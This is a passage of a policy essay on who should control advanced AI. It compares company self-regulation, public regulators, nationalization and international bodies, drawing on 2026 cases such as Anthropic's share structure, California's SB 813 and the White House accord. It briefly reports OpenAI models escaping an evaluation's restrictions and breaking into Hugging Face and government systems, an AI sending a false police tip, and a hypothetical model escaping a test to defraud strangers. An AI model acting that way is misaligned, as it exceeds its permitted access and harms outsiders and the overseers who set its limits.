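# Who should control transformative technologies: companies, states, international bodies or the public

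## What controlling a technology means, and who controls advanced AI now

Governments have long had to decide who should control powerful new technologies, including nuclear energy, genetic engineering and the internet. In early 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), asked publicly whether people should want an elected government or unelected private companies to have more power over advanced artificial intelligence. He was responding to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, over military uses of Anthropic's models, according to David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*.

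Altman leaned towards government. In Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as though they had more power than the state. He also wrote that it might be better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Later, in a podcast interview covered by TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*, he worried about a few powerful companies steering AI while ordinary people had no say. That concern adds the public as a third candidate for control, but leaves open what "power over AI" consists of.

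A transformative technology is one whose effects on a society would be comparable to those of electricity or nuclear weapons. Advanced AI is the main current candidate. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them.

### The rights that make up control

Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of rights that an owner can split up and hand to different people. Control of a technology works the same way. It contains at least five control rights:

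- to own the technology, which for AI means the trained parameters of a model and the company that has them;
- to direct its development, including what to build next and how fast;
- to permit its release (release authority), which covers both whether a model goes out and to whom;
- to set its uses;
- to collect its returns.

Laws and contracts never cover every case, so someone has to decide the ones they leave open. Economists call this power residual control, and it normally belongs to the owner. It is the main reason ownership still matters under heavy regulation. If a model turns out to have an ability that no rule covers, the owner decides what to do about it until the rules change.

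By mid-2026, several parties had some influence over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected technology companies and to organizations responsible for critical software. The National Security Agency, which runs US electronic intelligence, was a customer and reportedly used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. When Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, the US government had access to it restricted for a time, on the ground that someone had found a way around its safeguards. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, draws on press reports that the warning came from Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited, and the government gave no specifics. Nobody had settled beforehand who could decide on access, so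 Anthropic decided by default until the government objected.

The rights come apart inside the company too. On 20 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. It was the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, put its value at roughly $1.5 trillion. The buyers got Class A stock. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before such a sale, the company described how little that stock controls:

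- Class A stock carries returns and one vote per share. Class N stock, mostly for business partners, carries returns and no general vote.
- A single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and no returns.
- Class T stock, also without returns, lets a group of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect most of the board.
- Class E stock gives employees a vote on a few matters, again without returns.

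All the Class A holders acting together therefore have 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust chooses directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So "Anthropic controls Mythos" is only loosely true. Investors collect the returns, founders and trustees share in directing the company, and the government has shown that it can obstruct a release.

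### Why markets can misallocate a powerful technology, and why governments can too

The usual argument for leaving a product to private companies is that a sale happens only when buyer and seller both expect to gain. This works well for most products, but less well when a sale harms people other than those who gain from it.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, published by Tom's Hardware, also listed Australian and Canadian government systems among those affected. Neither Hugging Face nor the two governments had any part in OpenAI's decision to run the test.

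Suppose a new model is worth $2 billion to its developer and customers together, but has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to everyone else. The expected damage is $5 billion, so releasing the model leaves society $3 billion worse off on average. The developer and its customers still come out ahead, and will want to proceed unless the law makes them pay for the damage. Even such a law could fail, because a developer with only $100 billion in assets cannot pay more than that. Its expected bill would be $1 billion, which is still less than the $2 billion gained from the release.

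Public goods create the opposite problem, because markets supply too little of them. People can use a public good without leaving less for others, and a seller cannot easily exclude those who do not pay. Basic research is the standard example, and much knowledge about how to make AI safe is probably another, because a company that pays for it also helps its rivals. An article in Lawfare found roughly $23,000 of private AI investment for every dollar in the budget of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that supports AI researchers, though this compares a whole industry with one small programme. More usefully, the article reports that a national commission had called for $32 billion of non-defence AI research funding by fiscal year 2026, and that actual investment was about a tenth of that. This shortfall counts against the government as well, since public funding is the usual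 remedy.

Economies of scale, where the cost of each unit falls as a company produces more, also push the market towards a few sellers. Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount once, while serving one more customer costs little by comparison. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for infrastructure and compute (the computing power used to train and run models) in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Few companies can commit to such sums. Wroe thinks AI could become more concentrated than other industries, because models that write good code can help to build their successors, and a small lead might then grow until nobody could catch up.

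Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A Mozilla report from September 2026, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that they were just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

Although markets can go wrong in these ways, a government might not do better, for well-known reasons. Officials know less about a model than the people who built it. They may hear about an important training run too late, or lack the staff to check what a developer tells them.

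Officials may also end up serving the firms they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. At the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that Congress consider compulsory audits and give the government authority to block training or releases. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. He was using the term loosely, since no regulator existed yet, but his underlying concern is reasonable because compliance is another area with economies of scale.

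The other danger is that governments could abuse their control. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warned that badly designed state control could politicize models, protect favoured firms and turn AI into a surveillance tool. He also saw a conflict of interest when a government is a company's shareholder, customer and regulator, since it may become less willing to investigate that company.

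### The range from private to state control

At one end of the range, a company holds all five rights and is subject only to ordinary law. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. Under public regulation, the company keeps its ownership and returns, while a state agency takes over some of the release authority and limits how the technology is used. Under soft nationalization, the state gains growing control of private companies through contracts, security rules, equity stakes and legal orders, without fully owning them. At the other end, under full nationalization, the state takes ownership of the company.

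The boundaries between forms of control are unclear. The Cairo Review expected the United States to move in stages, first demanding information, then attaching conditions to training and release, then drawing developers into classified work, with seizure as a last resort. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggested that officials might create a single project under direct government control through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can require companies to accept defence contracts. Private investors would still own the companies but would lose most of the benefits of ownership.

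In an online discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, its authors drew the same lesson, that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a historical version of the argument, that states have always taken authority over the strategic uses of technologies with both civil and military value, without needing to own the underlying science. That seems broadly right about weapons, but it is a much weaker guide to who should decide how a hospital or a bank uses AI.

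A line from company to state also leaves out other countries. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four scenarios. They rated light-touch private development a high risk for misuse and a medium one for war. They rated a US national project low for misuse but high for war and for a lasting bad regime. They rated the risk of losing control of AI high in both. Only an internationally agreed halt scored low on all of these except the lasting bad regime, where it scored medium. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers at an institute that favours a halt, not measurements. Still, they suggest that moving along the line from company to state may replace one danger with another.

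The dispute is mainly among five positions. Two of them, control by an international body and control by the public, would take rights away from both companies and national governments, so they do not fit neatly on the range from company to government control.

| Who should control | Place on the range | Owns | Directs development | Permits release | Sets uses | Collects returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
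| Companies | Private control with self-regulation | Shareholders | Company | Company, under industry rules | Company, through its terms and contracts | Shareholders |
| Companies under a public regulator | Regulation | Shareholders | Company, within legal limits | Company, unless the regulator refuses | The law, then the company | Shareholders, after tax |
| The state | Soft to full nationalization | The state, or investors under state orders | The state | The state | The state | The treasury, or investors in part |
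| An international body | Above the range | Companies or states; in some plans the body itself | National developers, within agreed limits | The body, above an agreed level of capability | States, within agreed prohibitions | Owners, perhaps with a share for member countries |
| The public | Beside the range | Citizens, through a fund, a public option or open-weight models | Bodies that answer to citizens | The same bodies; for open-weight models, anyone with a copy | Users, within the law | Citizens |

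A public option is a publicly owned service that competes with private ones without replacing them. A proposal can also combine rows. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed running the research side like national laboratories and the computing side like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners, which falls somewhere between state and public control.

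The right to returns is probably the easiest to transfer on its own. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a fund for public benefit and Elon Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX, and that Altman had floated a 5% government stake in OpenAI. As reported, none of these plans came with much say over what the companies build or release.

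### Who holds the rights in December 2026

A few private American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead in advanced AI, with Chinese firms not far behind. The American companies own their models, direct the work and make most release decisions themselves. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but Görgen (2026) noted in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Two months later, several of the same companies were asking for binding rules. Ya Libnan found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first such appeal.

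The US government buys frontier models, tests them and sometimes intervenes. Under the order of 2 June 2026, companies can voluntarily give officials up to 30 days to test a model before release. *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman had confirmed a government review of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for these reviews. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the president's Super Intelligence Force told developers that reporting such incidents was "not optional". Companies therefore have formal authority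 over releases, but in practice they share it with the White House on terms that are not public.

Beijing has firmer tools, including compulsory registration of models, influence over who gets compute, and Communist Party channels into private firms. The Cairo Review called this state steering, and argued that a government with so many tools has little need to seize a company and some reason not to, since the company's best engineers might leave. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, saw both governments moving towards a say in when a frontier model is released and who may use it.

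No international body has power over the development of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested creating one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

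## The case for control by companies and industry-run rules

People who want companies to keep control of AI often begin with a problem that the economist Friedrich Hayek described in 1945. He argued that most of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, as facts about particular jobs, places and moments, and that no planner could gather it in time to use it. Prices convey some of this knowledge instead. If a hospital finds a model useful for reading scans, it pays to use the model more, and the developer learns about a need that no ministry had thought to ask about.

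Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI in June 2026. He described markets as a discovery process in which firms try many ideas and find out which work, and noted that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. Under state ownership, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. If they chose badly, the whole industry would share the mistake, whereas in a market a competitor can make money by correcting a rival's mistake.

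His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to reform it in the late 1970s, decided that the airlines had captured the board so completely that only abolishing it would help passengers. The case is good evidence against letting officials set prices and keep out competitors. It is weaker evidence against safety rules, because Congress freed the fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules in place.

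Customers can also leave. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take half the shares of the largest AI companies. It recalls the fear in the 2010s that Facebook would dominate for ever. The share of American teenagers using Facebook then fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Reason argues that turning Facebook into a regulated utility might have made its dominance permanent. Many of those teenagers used Instagram, which has the same owner, so the example is weaker than it looks. AI may offer a better one. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributed this partly to users disliking several of its models while OpenAI's were impressing people.

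But the threat of losing customers only restrains a company on matters those customers notice and care about. Hugging Face, for example, could not have prevented July's break-in by taking its business elsewhere.

The last argument for company control is that private ownership limits the state. The federal government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives it special powers over the company, and Thierer reports that it used them to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He fears that officials with similar powers over AI companies would pressure them over what their models tell people. Anthropic could argue with the Pentagon about military uses of its models because it owned the models. But by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, even though it owned no share in the developers. Private ownership seems to make state control harder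 and more visible, but does not rule it out.

These are mostly arguments against government ownership. Thierer himself accepts broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone. The arguments leave open who should write safety rules for frontier developers, and some advocates of private control think private regulators could do it.

### Private regulators with a public licence

The most detailed version of this case is *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, thought that many groups outside the AI industry would lobby a single government regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have something to lose from AI, and could press the regulator to slow it down or to require a licensed human to check its work. He also doubted that Congress would pay for a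 good regulator, since the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips lacks money and runs on outdated computer systems despite support from both parties. He questioned why people who distrust other monopolies assume that regulation must be a monopoly.

His alternative works like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission of officials and outside experts, which licenses private regulators. Applicants must show technical competence and independence from the industry, and the commission should license several of them.
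2. Each private regulator publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer can choose to join. If it does, its regulator certifies that it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
4. In return, the developer gets protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits over wrongful harm) when other people misuse its models to cause damage.
5. A developer that breaks the standards can lose this protection. It also has no protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
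6. The commission audits the private regulators from time to time, and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

The protection from lawsuits is the main reason to join. Ball defends it by comparing AI with the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will become just as basic to everything people do. Making developers pay for all misuse would then mean making them pay for much of human wrongdoing. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates he cites, victims receive only about half the money awarded, compared with 85% under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

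However, Ball does not propose such a scheme for AI. Someone harmed by a misused model could no longer sue the certified developer. They could still sue the person who misused it, but that person might be impossible to find or unable to pay.

Even with this protection, a developer stays liable for what its models do while it is using them itself. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers. The Hugging Face break-in, which came out of OpenAI's internal testing, would probably count too. Ball also suggests that legislators could limit full protection to smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, or the protection could end altogether.

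A more basic problem is that developers already have too little reason to care about harm to outsiders, and Ball's plan would remove some of the liability they now face. The plan would make people safer only if its audits prevented more misuse than the fear of lawsuits would. Ball wants to test this by letting developers choose between his system and the existing one. Their choices would show which system suits developers better, but that system could easily be the one that prevents less harm.

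Ball took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and licensed private regulators compete to achieve it at the lowest cost. Developers must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and can switch. Because joining is compulsory, nobody needs to offer protection from lawsuits as a reward. Ball would wait for better data on harms before setting such targets. He has a point, since a target for frequent harms like fraud would be fairly easy to check, but a target for catastrophes might appear to be met until the first catastrophe happened.

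### Shopping for the mildest regulator

If developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Ball would discourage this by making each client's protection depend on the conduct of the regulator's other clients. Suppose companies A and B both pick the most lenient regulator, and B's model causes a major disaster. The commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and A would then lose its protection along with B. So A has a reason to avoid a regulator that takes on careless clients.

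The strength of that reason depends on the numbers. Suppose five developers share a lax regulator, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster bad enough for the regulator to lose its licence. Each developer then has almost a 10% chance per year of losing its protection, mostly because of the other four. If the protection is worth $1 billion to a developer, the expected loss is about $96 million a year. Even if a stricter regulator carried no such risk, the developer would prefer the lax one whenever it saved the developer more than that amount on compliance each year.

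The threat to revoke a regulator's licence also has to be believable. There are few frontier developers, so one regulator might well certify most of them. Revoking its licence would then expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong and that the government relied on. Officials might look for reasons not to revoke it, and revocation would also come after the disaster. Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct.

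The same problem arose in finance before the 2008 crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could go elsewhere if they expected a better rating. Ball suggests requiring a private regulator's staff to give up their investments in AI companies, keeping people who have recently worked in the industry off its board, and limiting their share of the staff. These rules would help with personal conflicts of interest, but the regulator would still need to keep its clients.

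If the government set a minimum standard, companies would have less room to shop for a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark's targets could serve as that standard. But officials would again have to decide how safe is safe enough, which is part of what Ball hoped to avoid.

### What California kept of the idea

California came close to trying Ball's plan. An analysis for the state legislature names Fathom, where Ball was also a fellow, as the source of a bill called SB 813. Under an early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models as safe. If someone then sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

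Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has the final text, under which a state agency designates "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. An IVO must be independent of the companies it assesses, and the agency can suspend it or end its designation. The companies may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. However, an IVO could still lose future work from a company that is unhappy with its assessment.

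The presumption of reasonable care is gone. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also does not require any developer to hire an IVO. Mondaq's legal analysis, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, describes the wording as unclear but suggests that courts might count an audit in a company's favour. That is a small incentive to let outsiders inspect the business, especially as a critical audit might help the person suing.

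| | Ball's framework | Regulatory markets | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, but they choose the regulator | No |
| Who decides what counts as safe? | Each private regulator | The government sets outcomes; private regulators choose the methods | Each IVO proposes its methods; the agency sets the criteria for IVOs |
| What does a developer gain? | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others | Permission to operate | Evidence it can show a court |
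| What can happen to a lax private body? | It loses its licence and its clients lose their protection | It loses its licence | It loses its designation |

A companion law, AB 1405, sets stricter rules for auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state, and auditors may not review their own earlier work. On 18 September, Newsom also issued an order that moved the deadline for the IVO rules from January 2028 to May 2027. According to Mondaq, he also used the order to ask experts whether IVOs should work inside the offices of frontier developers and whether the state should require a government-verified "kill switch". Either step would make California's private auditors look more like part of the state.

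### How companies try to bind themselves

Other safeguards are inside the companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. This legal form requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors can cite this duty to justify turning down a profit, but outsiders have little power to hold them to it, because under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

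OpenAI has already tested a stronger arrangement. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and when it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it left the non-profit's board in charge. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but within days nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its compute. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

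The directors may have handled it badly, since they told staff and investors almost nothing about their reasons. But even a better-prepared board would have had the same problem, because it had only formal control of the company, and the company couldn't keep going without what the staff and Microsoft controlled.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which its non-profit would give up control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. When the restructuring finished in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. It kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. But the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, and almost the same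 people sat on both boards, so it is hard to imagine one overruling the other. OpenAI's original promise survived in part because public officials could enforce it. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has the same authority over it.

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust instead. Financial Express reports that, under the prospectus for the November listing, the trust can elect directors and remove the ones it elects. The trust is meant to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who between them know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The founders hold a single share that lets them choose the remaining directors, and they decide by majority vote how to use it.

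If Anthropic's trustees wanted to delay a model and the chief executive refused, they could replace their directors until the board had a majority willing to overrule or dismiss him. But if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees could then act together to overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff and chief executive defeated their board without any such formal power. The trust could therefore probably restrain a chief executive who had lost his colleagues' support, but not a united company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left, and he considers it a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety in particular.

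Anthropic argues that its founders are the safeguard. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the company's filing, which describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Freedom from shareholders is useful if the founders care more about safety than the shareholders do, but the shareholders may be the ones who care more. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, shareholder activists spent years raising concerns about child safety without success. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

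### The White House accord

The largest attempt at industry-run rules so far is the White House accord of 29 September. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Between them, WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) give its four commitments. Each company will:

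- introduce "robust internal controls" to monitor what its AI can do;
- set up internal teams to run them;
- work with an independent external auditor, who checks whether the controls work;
- form an independent committee of its board to oversee all this.

The accord has no legal force of its own, though Trump called it "morally binding". Some of the companies were already doing some of what it covers, or had promised to. A public promise can still gain a little legal force indirectly, because a listed company that falsely told investors it had passed an audit could be sued for misleading them. But the lawsuit would be over the false statement, so a company that openly abandoned the accord would be safe from it.

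In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to iDNES.cz, it is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. Anyone with that job who is also supposed to hold the companies to their promises has a conflict of interest, because a safety problem serious enough to delay a model would also threaten the lead. Clayton also oversees the National Security Agency, which is an Anthropic customer.

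The companies agreed to deadlines for their promises when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. By the same day, they are to announce how they will monitor their models' alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

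As far as the published terms show, each company will choose its own auditor. Unlike in Ball's framework, no body licenses the auditors. A company that picked a lenient auditor would risk nothing if one of that auditor's other clients caused a disaster. The audit reports go to the company's board, so in February outsiders may know only that the auditors have started work and the committees have met.

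## The case for private development under a public regulator

Under the White House accord, nobody outside a company can stop it from releasing a model. Supporters of public regulation want a government to have that power, and think the company can remain privately owned.

Supporters of this approach would divide control between the company and a public regulator. A company's engineers know the technology best and its investors gain from making it useful, so the company should go on owning its models, directing the work and collecting the returns. But an authority that answers to the public, through a legislature and the courts, should decide how much risk the company may impose on outsiders. Aircraft makers already work this way. Boeing designs its own airliners and keeps the profits, but no airline can carry passengers in a new type until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified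 it.

In the earlier example, a model worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. Releasing it would benefit society on average once the developer got that chance below 0.4%, and a regulator could refuse permission until then. Unlike a lawsuit after the event, this would work even if the developer could never pay for the damage. But nobody can measure a 0.4% chance of an AI catastrophe, so a real regulator would have to rely on rougher evidence, mostly tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up.

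The heads of two frontier developers published plans for a public regulator in the summer of 2026. The details deserve a close reading because their own companies would have to obey it.

### Amodei's plan, after aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He had previously supported only disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew quite what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have created a lot of paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thinks Mythos's hacking abilities changed that. He now wants qualified third parties to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or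 reverse a release only on those grounds.

Anthropic (2026) published the details in a framework alongside the essay. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also hire at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, get access to the most capable models, and publish a review that included any disagreements with the company.

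Anthropic offers legislators a range of options for blocking a model. Under the main option, an agency could step in if a developer skipped the required reports, used an unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also step in if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, ban the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court for any of these penalties or restrictions and forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

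Anthropic's framework is looser than aviation regulation. A new airliner needs FAA approval before it can fly, but the framework has no general rule that a model must wait for approval. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which might be months old, so a model could reach the public before any outsider had finished assessing it. If the agency may not use its own judgement, it matters a great deal who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic admits that companies might shop around for a lenient one. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

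OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in that proposal could not block a release.

### Hassabis's plan, after finance

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, based his model on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry pays for FINRA and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. That makes it a self-regulatory organization. Federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join.

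In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a similar standards body for AI, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. The industry would provide most of the money, since good staff and large-scale tests are expensive. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It would consult developers when writing its early tests, then build its own secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

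Hassabis's plan starts more gently than Amodei's, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a power to block releases "from Day 1". But it could end up stricter. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, which is much closer to how the FAA treats an airliner. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready.

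Hassabis also leaves out much of what makes FINRA work. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a broker who still objects can go to court. Hassabis mentions federal oversight of his body, but doesn't say which agency would provide it or who would hear appeals. That omission could cause legal trouble. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably cannot have the final word on such a matter. An AI standards body that wanted to block a dangerous model quickly might likewise need a federal official to confirm the decision first.

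Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a similar body. The White House accord that followed in September does not include one.

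### What European and American law already provides

The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

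A developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's permission, but the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and, if those leave doubts, evaluate the model. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This resembles Anthropic's framework, except that the European regulator can act on its own evaluation.

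The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is much weaker and deals only with cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

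Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs. The section on frontier models in Trump's executive order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval.

| | Amodei's plan | Hassabis's plan | EU AI Act | US order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The legislature names four risks; an agency keeps the guidance current | The standards body | EU law, with a code of practice | The NSA, for cyber capabilities only |
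| Who tests? | The developer, then an outside evaluator or a government agency | The standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The developer; the AI Office can also test | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees |
| Who pays? | Developers, perhaps through a common fund, or the government | Mostly the industry | The developer for its tests, the EU for its own | The government for its own tests |
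| Who can block a model? | An agency, directly or through a court | Nobody at first; later, the standards body | The Commission | Nobody under this order |
| Who hears appeals? | The courts, on a fast track | Hassabis does not say | The EU courts | Nobody; the order creates no enforceable rights |

The order also leaves federal departments' existing legal powers unchanged. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used one of these powers to require a licence for two models.

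### The Fable 5 episode

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

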